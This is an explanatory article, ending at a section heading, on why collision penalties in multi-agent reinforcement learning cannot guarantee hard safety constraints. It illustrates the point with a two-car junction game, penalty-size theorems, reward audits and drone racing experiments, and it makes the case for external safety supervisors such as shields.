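# Why reward design alone cannot guarantee safety in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the case for external safety supervisors

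## What does it mean for learning agents to be safe together?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, and after each action it receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. It chooses actions based on its observations using a rule called a policy, usually a neural network. Training gradually changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents this way in a shared environment. Its applications include traffic management, robot teams and autonomous driving, where one bad action can wreck a machine or injure a person.

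Designers often deal with such dangers by subtracting a penalty from the reward when something unwanted happens. The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that penalties, and the related practice of ending a run at the first violation, were more popular than methods that treat safety as a separate constraint. It also noted that neither practice guarantees safety. How much that matters depends on what a designer means by "safe", which can refer to several quite different demands.

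### The Markov game

The usual mathematical description of several agents learning side by side is the Markov game. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build it from a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, one reward function per agent and a discount factor. A state s describes the environment at one moment. All agents act at once, and their choices together form the joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ). The transition function gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that the environment moves from s to s′, and agent i then receives the reward Rⁱ(s, a, s′). Each agent i looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

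Σₜ γᵗ Rⁱ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Both P and Rⁱ take the whole joint action as their input, so no agent settles its own reward alone, let alone the next state.

The junction game is about the smallest example in which this matters. Two cars reach a crossing from different roads, and each chooses "go" or "yield". They collide only if both go. Suppose that crossing is worth 1 to a car, that waiting is worth 0, and that a collision costs each car 10:

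| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | collision: −10 for each | A gets 1, B gets 0 |
| **Car A yields** | A gets 0, B gets 1 | 0 for each |

In this version each car has its own reward. In a cooperative game all agents receive the same team reward, such as the number of cars that get across. Other games are purely competitive, and many mix cooperation and competition.

Real agents rarely see the full state. For the cooperative case, Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives each agent a local policy that chooses an action from that agent's own history of observations and actions. The joint policy is then a product policy, in which the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual probabilities. At the junction, if car A goes with probability p and car B independently goes with probability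 q, they collide with probability pq. This is zero only if one of the cars never goes in that situation. A traffic light avoids this problem by giving both drivers a shared signal, which a product policy lacks.

### Learning beside other learners

Amato sorts training schemes by where information is available. In a fully centralised scheme, a single controller sees all observations and picks the joint action. This turns the team into one large agent, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint actions. At the other extreme, each agent learns and acts as though it were alone. The most common scheme, centralised training with decentralised execution, lies between these two. The software paper *Mava* (2021) describes how it works. During training, a central unit receives the global state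 or everyone's observations together with all the agents' actions. This unit is most often a "critic" network that estimates how well the agents are doing. After training, the developers remove the central unit and each agent's policy runs on its own.

Deployment is the difficult step for safety. Some part of the system observes the agents' joint action during training, but no part does afterward unless the designers add a replacement.

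A central unit is useful because each agent has to learn in an environment that keeps changing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this difficulty to each agent's policy changing the environment the others face. Amato considers an agent that ignores this and runs Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, on its own data. The agent's estimates are averages over whatever the other agents were doing at the time. At the junction, suppose car B currently yields on 80 per cent of approaches. Going is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 to car A on average, and A learns to yield. If B later becomes more cautious and yields 95 per cent of the time, going is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and A should learn to go, even though the road, the cars and the penalty haven't changed.

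Because of this, MARL has weaker mathematical guarantees than single-agent learning. Q-learning provably converges to the best policy for one agent that sees the full state, given enough exploration and a suitable learning rate. Independent Q-learners may not converge, and Amato reports that no known MARL algorithm is guaranteed to reach the global optimum when agents see only part of the state. Any safety argument based on what the optimal policy would never do therefore needs further justification before it applies to the policies that training produces.

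### Three demands that go by the name of safety

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. Let cₖ measure the violation at step k. At the junction, cₖ is 1 if the cars collide and 0 otherwise.

The weakest safety requirement is that violations be few on average. An expected-cost constraint sets a limit d on the expected total cost of a run: E[Σ cₖ] ≤ d. Brunke and colleagues place it at their lowest level of safety, alongside penalties, where the system only encourages safe behaviour. Yet *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls it the prevailing formalism in safe reinforcement learning. The survey also gives a multi-agent version, a constrained Markov game in which every agent can have cost functions as well as a reward. The constraint does not restrict how violations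 are distributed across runs. An average limit of one collision per run allows one collision in every run, or ninety-nine runs without collisions and one with a hundred.

A stricter designer bounds the probability of a violation. Brunke and colleagues write this as Pr(cₖ ≤ 0) ≥ p for every step k. A bound on each step can be much weaker than the same bound on a whole run. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, a run of a thousand steps has no violations with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Kushwaha and colleagues discuss the whole-run bound, which requires the probability of any violation during the run to stay below some small δ.

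The strictest form of safety is a hard constraint, where cₖ ≤ 0 at every step of every run. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), a joint policy satisfies the safety condition only if every execution it can generate does, however improbable. Torque limits on a robot arm and minimum distances between vehicles are typical hard constraints because one breach can do permanent damage.

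These demands are less distinct in theory than this suggests. Garg and colleagues point out that an expected-cost constraint becomes a hard one if the cost can never be negative and the limit is exactly zero, because non-negative terms average zero only when they are all zero. The difficulty is showing that the expected cost is zero. Even after a thousand test runs without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as about one collision in 330 runs, at 95 per cent confidence.

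From here on, "guarantee" means that a hard constraint holds. This standard is demanding and not always sensible. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) see a lot of potential in the softer methods where unsafe actions do no major damage, partly because those methods need no explicit model of the environment.

A hard guarantee does need a safety check. Krasowski and colleagues describe one that approves a proposed action only if every state that could result satisfies the safety rules and leaves at least one further action that the check would also approve. The second condition rules out states such as a car that has not hit anything yet but is already going too fast to stop. If a system starts in a safe state with an approved action available, taking that action leads to another such state, so by induction the system can stay safe for the whole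 run by taking only approved actions.

The whole chain depends on knowing "every state that could result", and only a model can supply that list. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be conformant, meaning that it may be cruder than reality but must cover everything safety-relevant that the real system can do. Such a model may rule out some harmless actions. But if it assumes better brakes than the car has, the proof remains valid for the model and the car can still crash. Brunke and colleagues make the same point about the whole field, that guarantees come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. The safety rule itself may also be narrower than it sounds. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often settle in practice for "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by somebody else does not count as a violation.

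### During training and after it

A safety guarantee can cover the finished policies, the learning process, or both. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents on a small grid map, each of which can move left, move right or stay put. An agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal cell and −1 for a collision. The negative reward cannot completely prevent collisions during learning, because the agents have to try actions, including unsafe ones, to discover their results.

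How serious this is depends on where training happens. In a simulator, a collision only wastes some computing time. With physical robots, or agents that keep learning after deployment, it can damage hardware or cause worse harm. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that most theoretical results concern the final policy, and that keeping the intermediate policies safe is much harder and typically requires extra assumptions, such as a safe starting policy.

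Training entirely in simulation does not solve the problem either. Krasowski and colleagues note that even with a correctly defined reward, the trained policy has no guarantee of safety, because learned policies struggle in states unlike those they trained on. In a multi-agent system, the other agents can create more unfamiliar states if they behave differently after deployment than they did in training.

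### Why collision avoidance is a joint constraint

Some safety rules can be divided among the agents. Garg and colleagues classify obstacle avoidance and speed limits as local properties because each robot's own state is enough to check them. Collision avoidance between robots is a global property. It requires the distance ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ between the positions of any two robots to stay above a safe radius, which can't be checked from one robot's position alone. Keeping a team's radio network connected is also a global property, because whether one drone may fly away depends on whether another is still bridging the gap.

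Adalat and colleagues give a minimal example with the same structure as the junction game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe combination is (1, 1). Whether 1 is safe for the first agent therefore depends on what the second agent does. If a designer permits an action only when it is safe against anything the other agent might do, both agents must always choose 0. At the junction, this means both cars yield forever. The rule guarantees safety, but it also forbids the two safe joint actions, (0, 1) and (1, 0), that let a car cross.

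The same structure makes costs hard to divide among agents. If the total cost were a sum of terms that each depended on only one agent's action, the total would stay low as long as every agent kept its own term low. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that many safety constraints, including collision avoidance, cannot be split this way. Assigning fixed costs to "go" and "yield" cannot reproduce a cost that appears only when both cars go. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues call safety among several agents an emergent property because it depends on how the agents' behaviour fits together.

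### Reward design and external supervision

Reward design means choosing what goes into the reward function, including penalties. In the simplest form, the designer replaces the task reward r with r − λc, where c measures safety violations and λ is the weight of the penalty. The designer can fix λ by hand or let an algorithm adjust it during training, in which case λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Either way, the penalty changes the policy through learning, by altering the reward that the policy is trained to increase.

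An external safety supervisor is a component outside the learned policy that checks each proposed action and can change or replace it. Garg and colleagues write it as a function that takes the current state and the policy's output and returns the action the system will carry out. At the junction, it could leave three of the four joint actions unchanged and turn (go, go) into (go, yield). In the literature, Krasowski and colleagues find three types of intervention. The supervisor may replace an unsafe action with a safe one, adjust it to the nearest safe action, or remove unsafe actions from the options before the policy chooses. Shields enforce a formal safety rule, barrier filters make small corrections to continuous actions such as steering, and other supervisors hand control to a backup policy such as braking to a stop.

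The case for supervisors is that they block unsafe actions, while a penalty only changes which actions agents prefer. Two cars trained with a penalty can still choose (go, go), and whether they do depends on how well both have learned. A working supervisor keeps the junction clear however often the cars propose (go, go). *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states more generally that any policy under a shield is safe, which includes the policies of early training.

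Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some finite penalty is provably large enough for the optimal policy to satisfy the constraints, which makes it hard to dismiss reward design entirely. But this result applies only to the optimal policy, and MARL offers no general assurance of reaching one. The supervisor's guarantee is also conditional. It depends on a model that covers what the real system can do and a supervisor that sees enough of the joint action to judge it. Engineers can check parts of that model before any agent acts, for example by measuring a car's braking distance, but they have to train the agents to find out which policy they will learn.

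## Can a large enough penalty make a single agent safe?

Reward design is most likely to succeed with a single learning agent. Other cars may share the road, but if they follow a fixed pattern of behaviour, the designer can treat them as part of the environment. The designer then only has to choose the size of the penalty, and can make it so large that no task reward could make up for an accident. This provably works under certain conditions, but when accidents are rare, the penalty has to be very large, and a penalty of that size causes problems for learning.

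### The arithmetic of rare accidents

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a car that learns to overtake. Each run earns a total reward between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes, or −r if there is an accident. If accidents have probability p, they lower the expected reward by only pr. When pr is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score higher than a careful one. To keep the accident probability down to p, the designer therefore needs r to be far larger than 1/p. For driving, they suggest p = 10⁻⁹, so r must be far larger than a billion.

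A penalty of that size makes the reward extremely noisy. The variance of R is E[R²] − (E[R])². Accidents alone contribute pr² to the first term, and the average reward can be no further from zero than pr + (1 − p). This gives their Lemma 3:

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr².

The approximation holds when p is tiny and r is large compared with 1/p. If p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, accidents lower the expected reward by 10, but the variance is about 10¹¹ and the standard deviation about 316,000. Estimating the expected reward with a standard error of 0.1 by simple averaging would then take about 10¹³ runs. Policy gradient methods, which adjust a neural network using averages of this kind, have the same noise at every update. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem, because the baseline becomes just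 as hard to estimate.

The agent also learns nothing from the penalty until its first accident, which takes 1/p runs on average, or a billion here. A run lasts about 25 seconds in the merging task they study later, so a billion runs amount to almost 800 years of driving.

These figures assume that accidents occur at their natural rate and that the agent learns about danger only from the penalty. Designers can relax both assumptions. A simulator can stage dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) recommends adding a continuous penalty for risky driving, such as one that grows as the time to a likely collision shrinks, so that the agent also learns from near misses. Such measures can make learning much faster, but they also change what the agent optimises, and the designer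 still has to decide how much a near miss should count against a completed overtake.

### The penalties that designers chose

Published driving rewards have been far less strict than this. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and studied the reward functions of ten in detail. For nine of those ten, they could estimate the total reward for a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and for one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher reward, although almost anyone would rather leave the car parked than drive it into a certain crash.

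To measure how much risk a reward function tolerates, they borrowed the idea of an indifference point from utility theory. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability q and otherwise ends in the halfway crash. Writing G for the total reward of a trip, they solved

G(parked) = q · G(success) + (1 − q) · G(crash)

for q. At this value, the reward function scores driving and staying parked equally. There are then q/(1 − q) successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself comes after half a trip, so the car covers (q/(1 − q) + 0.5) × (trip length) per collision. If success is worth 100, parking 0 and a crash −900, then q is 0.9, and on one-kilometre trips the reward function accepts a collision every 9.5 km. To demand 100,000 km per collision, the designer would have to set the crash at about −10 million.

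Knox and colleagues compared the results with American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most collisions per kilometre. They also roughly estimated the collision risk of a legally drunk driver of that age by multiplying the group's risk by 37. All nine reward functions would score driving above parking for a car that crashed as often as the drunk teenager, and even the strictest would do so for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often.

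This finding concerns what driving would be acceptable under the reward functions, and the trained cars may have driven better. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing game, where road safety standards don't apply. The audit is also several years old. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the reward functions it covered added up terms for safety, progress and comfort without giving safety priority. The simplest collision penalties were the same for a light bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. The review found no framework for validating driving rewards apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues. It did not repeat their calculation on newer reward functions, so it is unclear whether collision penalties have become stricter.

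The low penalties probably result partly from how rewards are designed, and not only from carelessness. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned something satisfactory. A designer who works this way will tend to reject a penalty so large that the car learns to stay still.

### When a finite penalty is enough

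A sufficient penalty can exist even when the penalties tried in practice fail. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a sufficient finite penalty always exists for deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The proof uses the viability kernel, the set of all states from which the system can avoid failure forever. A car already going too fast to stop in time is outside it. Above some finite penalty, every optimal controller that starts inside the kernel stays there and collects as much task reward as the best controller under a hard constraint to avoid failure. Raising the penalty further preserves both properties, so in theory the designer can simply choose a very large penalty.

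A calculation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) shows where such a penalty comes from. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, and that after failing the agent receives −K at every step forever. Task rewards lie between R_min and R_max per step. The unsafe action earns at most R_max per step until the failure and −K per step from then on, while a safe action leaves the agent able to earn at least R_min per step indefinitely. Comparing the discounted totals, the safe action is better whenever

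K > (R_max − R_min)/γᴴ − R_max.

With task rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of K = 0.11 is enough if failure always follows within 10 steps. If failure can take 500 steps, K has to exceed about 151, because discounting shrinks distant penalties.

These penalties are modest and do not contain the factor 1/p, because in a deterministic system every action either leaves a way to stay safe or leads to certain failure. No policy can gain a little extra reward by accepting a one-in-a-billion risk, so the problem that worried Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues does not arise. As experimental support for penalties, Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robot tasks in which penalty methods found controllers that satisfied the constraints, and did better than a well-known algorithm designed specifically for constrained problems. They also acknowledge that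 the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

### The Minmax penalty

Roads are not deterministic, since tyres slip and other drivers get distracted. The strongest result in favour of penalties also covers random environments. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) conclude in *ROSARL* that a single reward number is enough to solve tasks safely. In their setting, a run ends when the agent reaches one of several terminal states, some of which are unsafe. The designer replaces the reward for reaching an unsafe state with a penalty. The Minmax penalty is the smallest one that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. A policy is safe here if it keeps the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as the environment permits.

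The size of the penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest time, in expected steps, that a policy may take to reach a terminal state. The controllability C is the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending up in an unsafe state. C equals 1 when the agent's actions fully determine the outcome, and it approaches 0 as chance takes over. The theorem states that if the reward for every unsafe state is below

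(R_min − R_max) · D/C,

then every optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, for any task rewards between R_min and R_max.

If a policy is not as safe as possible, some other policy reduces the risk by at least C. The riskier policy can gain at most R_max − R_min per step over about D steps, or (R_max − R_min) · D in total, but its probability of incurring the penalty is higher by at least C. Once C times the penalty exceeds the greatest possible gain, the extra expected penalty always outweighs the gain. With task rewards between 0 and 1 and a diameter D of 100 steps, the threshold for the penalty is 100 when C is 1 and 100,000 when C is 0.001.

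Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the choice of penalty with a "chain-walk", a very small environment whose states form a chain. They trained an agent under a range of penalties and recorded how often the resulting optimal policy failed and how many steps training took. Too small a penalty could make the optimal policy unsafe, and too large a penalty could lengthen training.

A single car at the junction faces a similar choice. Suppose it collides with probability 0.02 if it crosses at once, and with probability 0.01 if it first waits for a better view. Crossing earns a reward of 1 either way, waiting carries a penalty of 0.1, and a collision carries a penalty of K. Waiting has the higher expected reward when 0.01K is greater than 0.1, so K has to exceed 10. If waiting reduced the risk by only 0.0001, K would have to exceed 1,000.

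The first version of the theory, in 2023, treated the formula as the exact dividing line between safe and unsafe penalties. The 2024 version proves only that the Minmax penalty lies between a lower and an upper bound. It also proves that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), avoids the calculation. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty. This works with any learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. In the experiments, agents learned safe policies for complex continuous control tasks. But the agent learns these estimates as it trains, so the penalty is not guaranteed to be large enough when the agent makes its early mistakes.

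### How much the theorem grants

Minimising the probability of harm does not necessarily eliminate it. At the junction, the careful car still collides on one crossing in a hundred. Harm also persisted in the researchers' grid-world experiments, where the agent starts beside a pool of lava and sometimes slips. As slipping became more frequent, the agent learned a larger penalty and switched to a longer, safer route, yet its failure rate rose.

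This objection is weaker than it may seem. If at least one policy in the environment has zero risk, a policy that minimises risk also has zero risk, so the hard constraint holds. If no such policy exists, an external supervisor can't achieve zero risk either.

The size of the penalty is a more serious difficulty. As C approaches 0, the bound grows without limit, so rare accidents are a problem again. If the safest policy causes one fewer accident per billion runs than a slightly riskier one, C is at most 10⁻⁹, and the formula gives a penalty at least a billion times that for a fully controllable environment of the same diameter.

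Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) derived a similar scaling in a different way in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*. They wanted to keep the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a limit d to at most α. Let Δ be the expected task reward the agent gives up by respecting the limit in every run. They proved that a penalty weight of Δ/(αd) is enough, provided the agent can see how much cost it has already accumulated. With Δ and d both equal to 1, a weight of a billion therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most one in a billion. A smaller weight may be enough in a particular environment, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

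Their theorem uses an infinite weight to rule out violations altogether. *The Weakest Link* (2026) contains a related proof that the constraint holds with probability 1 as the penalty goes to infinity. It also notes that if no available policy can satisfy the constraint, every policy scores minus infinity in the limit, and the reward no longer distinguishes a slightly unsafe policy from a disastrous one. An infinite penalty is in effect a hard constraint. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) makes the same connection, and enforces strict avoidance of failure with a filter outside the learned policy.

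### From optimal policies to trained ones

These theorems all concern optimal policies, which training seldom produces in a complex environment. Some popular algorithms don't even optimize for the policy with the highest reward, because they add a bonus for entropy (randomness in the choice of actions) to keep the agent exploring. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the work of Massiani and colleagues to this case. With the bonus, a large enough penalty brings the policy within any chosen tolerance δ of safety, but the result no longer guarantees exact safety.

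A reward function therefore has to give the top score to the right policy and also rank the imperfect policies that training may produce. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, showed that for any fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, some reward function makes that rule optimal. This is consistent with the penalty theorems. Ranking all policies correctly is much harder. Suppose a designer wants every policy that meets a safety threshold to rank above every policy that misses it, with task reward deciding the order among those that meet it. Skalse and Abate proved that no ordinary reward function can produce this ranking, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

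A single reward can combine safety and task performance only as a weighted sum. Suppose the limit is one collision per thousand trips. Going from 0.9 to 1.1 collisions crosses the limit and going from 0.5 to 0.7 does not, but a weighted sum deducts the same amount for both changes. Enough extra task reward can offset either deduction.

In a path-planning example from *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), an agent has to reach a target, and an unsafe region lies across the shortest route. Under a penalty, the best path is short but runs partly through the unsafe region. Under a rule that compares paths on safety first and length only afterwards, the best path avoids the region entirely. A heavier penalty might also have kept the path out of the region, so the example doesn't prove that every penalty would fail, but it shows that a penalty can look reasonable and still make a risky path the best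 one.

### What an oversized penalty does to learning

Enormous penalties interfere with learning in practice, even though larger penalties do no harm in theory. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and to an ill-conditioned problem, in which small errors in the estimates have large effects on the solution. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, but designers often can't compute it.

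To illustrate the exploration problem, suppose the reward is 1 for a crossing, 0 for staying parked and minus 1 billion for a collision. A beginner that collides on half its attempts loses about 500 million per attempt on average. Even if it improved to one collision in a million attempts, it would still lose about 1,000 per attempt. Parking remains the better choice until the collision rate falls below about one in a billion. An agent that learns early that parking is better will stop driving, and so stop gaining the experience it needs to drive well.

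Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a collision penalty strict enough to pass the test in their audit could trap the agent in a policy of not moving. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Algorithms can also adjust the weight automatically during training, though this brings its own difficulties. Jiang and colleagues' theorem recommends an infinite weight for strict safety, but their practical algorithm lowers the weight instead, to keep the policy from becoming too conservative. It reduces the weight by 5 per cent, down to a set minimum, whenever the highest total cost in recent runs stays within the limit.

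Refusing to move can be the optimal policy. In the junction example with collision risks of 0.02 and 0.01, the careful crossing has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.01K. If the car may also stay parked for a reward of 0, parking is optimal for every penalty K above 90. Only penalties between 10 and 90 produce a car that waits for a better view and then crosses. The Minmax theorem applies only to policies that eventually reach a terminal state, so it does not cover parking. Parking is the right policy if a 1 per cent collision risk is unacceptable, but it does not give the designer a car that crosses junctions.

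### Taking the hard constraint out of the reward

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard constraints belong outside the learning process, so they split their driving policy into two parts. A learned component observes the traffic and outputs "desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby car ("give way", "take way" or "offset", meaning keep clear of it). A conventional trajectory planner, which involves no learning, then converts the desires into a path.

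The planner represents a path as ten points spaced a tenth of a second apart, and scores it on each way it departs from the desires, with larger departures scoring higher. If another car is labelled "give way", for example, a path scores higher unless it reaches the point where the two routes cross at least half a second after that car. The planner looks for the path with the lowest total score that also satisfies two hard constraints: it must stay on the road, and it must not come close to the predicted position of any other vehicle at nearly the same moment. However badly the learned component chooses its desires, the planner will not carry out a path that breaks these rules.

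This division removes the need for a billion-point penalty. Because preventing accidents no longer depends on the reward, the reward can focus on comfort and progress, which ordinary experience provides plenty of information about. To reduce the noise further, the researchers split each driving decision into a series of smaller choices, such as whether to change lanes and then whether to accelerate. This shortened the sequences the agent had to learn from, from about 250 steps to roughly a tenth of that.

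They tried the system on a "double merge", in which cars enter a shared stretch of road from both sides and many need to cross to the other side. The learned component first imitated human drivers. It then practised in a simulator, where two groups of cars took turns learning while the other group's policies stayed fixed. The software and some of the data were proprietary, and the researchers call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. They reported no collision rates and no comparison with a car trained on penalties alone, so only the variance argument and the logic of the planner support their design.

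That logic can also fail, because the planner checks its path against where it predicts the other vehicles will be. If another driver brakes or swerves unexpectedly, a path that satisfied every constraint can still end in a collision. Prediction is even harder when the other drivers are learning agents whose behaviour changes in response to the car's own.

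## What goes wrong with penalties when agents interact?

A penalty that keeps one car safe in predictable traffic can fail when the other cars are also learning. The junction game is small enough that we can show why with exact algebra. The game is invented and far simpler than a real crossing, but similar failures appear in experiments with simulated cars, robots and drones.

### The junction game with two learners

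Suppose first that the cars are selfish. A car earns 1 if it goes alone and 0 if it yields, and each car loses K if both go. If car B goes with probability q, going is worth (1 − q) − qK to car A, while yielding is worth 0. The two options are equally good when

q = 1/(1 + K).

If both cars go with this probability, neither can gain by changing its own policy, so the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium in which the two cars behave alike, and in it they collide with probability 1/(1 + K)², which is above zero for every finite K. With a penalty of 10 they collide about once in 121 meetings, and with a penalty of 98 about once in 9,801. A rate of one in a billion would take a penalty of about 31,600. Each car's expected reward in this equilibrium is exactly 0, the same as if it always yielded.

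This is consistent with the single-agent theory. Massiani and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment, such as the junction, some finite penalty is enough to make every optimal policy safe, but their theorem assumes a single decision-maker. A central controller that chose for both cars would send one through and hold the other back, whatever the size of the penalty. When the cars choose separately, the risk to each comes from the other's choice, which it can't see when making its own.

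Giving the cars a common goal doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the team earns 1 if exactly one car goes, loses K if both go and earns 0 if both wait. Suppose also that the cars run the same network and see the same thing, so that each independently goes with the same probability p. The expected team reward is

2p(1 − p) − Kp² = 2p − (2 + K)p².

The team's average reward is highest at p = 1/(2 + K), where it equals 1/(2 + K). For K = 98, each car goes on 1 per cent of approaches, they collide once in 10,000 meetings, and the team earns 0.01 per meeting, compared with 1 for a coordinated team. Raising K to 998 cuts collisions to one in a million meetings but also cuts the team's reward to 0.001.

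A more sophisticated reward function would not help these cars, because it can only change p. The probability that exactly one car crosses is 2p(1 − p), which is at most a half, and at that maximum the cars collide in a quarter of their meetings. Collisions are ruled out only when p = 0, and then neither car crosses.

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dilemma in more realistic robot tasks. Policies learned with a small penalty violated the safety constraints, while those learned with a large penalty performed worse on the task.

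The algebra depends heavily on the cars being alike. The game has two other equilibria, in which one car always goes and the other always yields. Both are completely safe, and in the team version both earn the full reward of 1. Cars that learn separately may well end up in one of them, because as soon as A goes slightly more often than 1/(1 + K), B does best to yield, which makes going even more attractive to A. A traffic light, a priority rule or any visible difference between the cars can also select a safe equilibrium, even if both cars run the same network. The cars can also sort out the order over time if a car can start to move, notice the other doing the same and back off for a random interval. The penalty gives both cars a reason to avoid a collision but doesn't settle which should yield.

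### Miscoordination

Agents usually settle that question with a convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that they need to know only so that they can coordinate, such as driving on the right. Many conventions can be equally good, and separate training runs may arrive at different ones.

Suppose two manufacturers train their cars in pairs, using the same reward. The first maker's cars learn that north–south traffic goes first, and the second maker's cars learn that east–west traffic does. Neither fleet has any collisions, and both earn the highest possible team reward. Then the fleets meet:

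| | East–west car from maker 1 | East–west car from maker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **North–south car from maker 1** | north–south car crosses | collision |
| **North–south car from maker 2** | both wait | east–west car crosses |

In one of the mixed pairings the cars collide every time, and in the other neither car ever crosses. A larger penalty would not have prevented this, because each fleet had already stopped colliding during training, so the penalty no longer affected what the fleet learned.

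Language models also devised incompatible strategies for Brittle Bridge, a two-player crossing game described in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT 5.2 each produced a way of deciding who crosses first, but the two didn't work together. GPT 5.2's strategy included a random back-off for when both players step onto the bridge at once. DeepSeek V3.2's more complex strategy performed poorly even when paired with itself. These models had not learned from collision penalties, so the example shows only that two workable conventions can clash.

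Identical agents can also collide because they have no convention at all. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained some racing drones to fly the course alone, with no view of other drones. When four copies of one such policy raced in simulation, they took the same line and had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate. This is an extreme case, because the drones could not detect each other.

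### Unfamiliar partners

Collision penalties can fail even when agents can observe each other. Geles and colleagues also trained groups of four drones together, each with its own network. The drones could observe their opponents, and the reward included penalties for flying too close and for colliding. Drones that trained together avoided each other almost perfectly, because each had learned to avoid its particular partners and the group had settled on compatible racing lines. When the researchers raced copies of one drone's policy against each other, the drones completed only about 60 per cent of the race on average before crashing.

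In a cross-play test, researchers pair agents that did not train together and compare their score with that of the original partners. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) notes that joint training often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among the agents that formed them. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) treats a large gap between the two scores as a sign of such conventions.

The gap does not always appear. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving policies from five separate training runs did about as well with each other as with partners from their own run, possibly because lanes and road layouts give every policy the same cues about who should go where. But the five runs used the same training method and differed only in their random seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* proposes the harder test of pairing agents trained with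 different implementations of the same algorithm. Driving policies from competing manufacturers would probably differ even more.

More varied training partners also help. Geles and colleagues trained other drones in a "league", where a learner raced earlier versions of itself three-quarters of the time and otherwise faced opponents from a pool of 20 other policies, including the reckless ones that had trained alone. In races between copies of the same policy, averaged over all group sizes, league-trained drones crashed 23.30 per cent of the time, compared with 77.99 per cent for drones trained alone. This is strong evidence that ordinary penalties can teach much safer behaviour when the training partners are varied enough. The result is still far from a hard guarantee of safety, and race completion fell from about 90 per cent with four drones to 56 per cent with eight, twice as many as they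 had trained with.

### Blame assigned to the wrong agent

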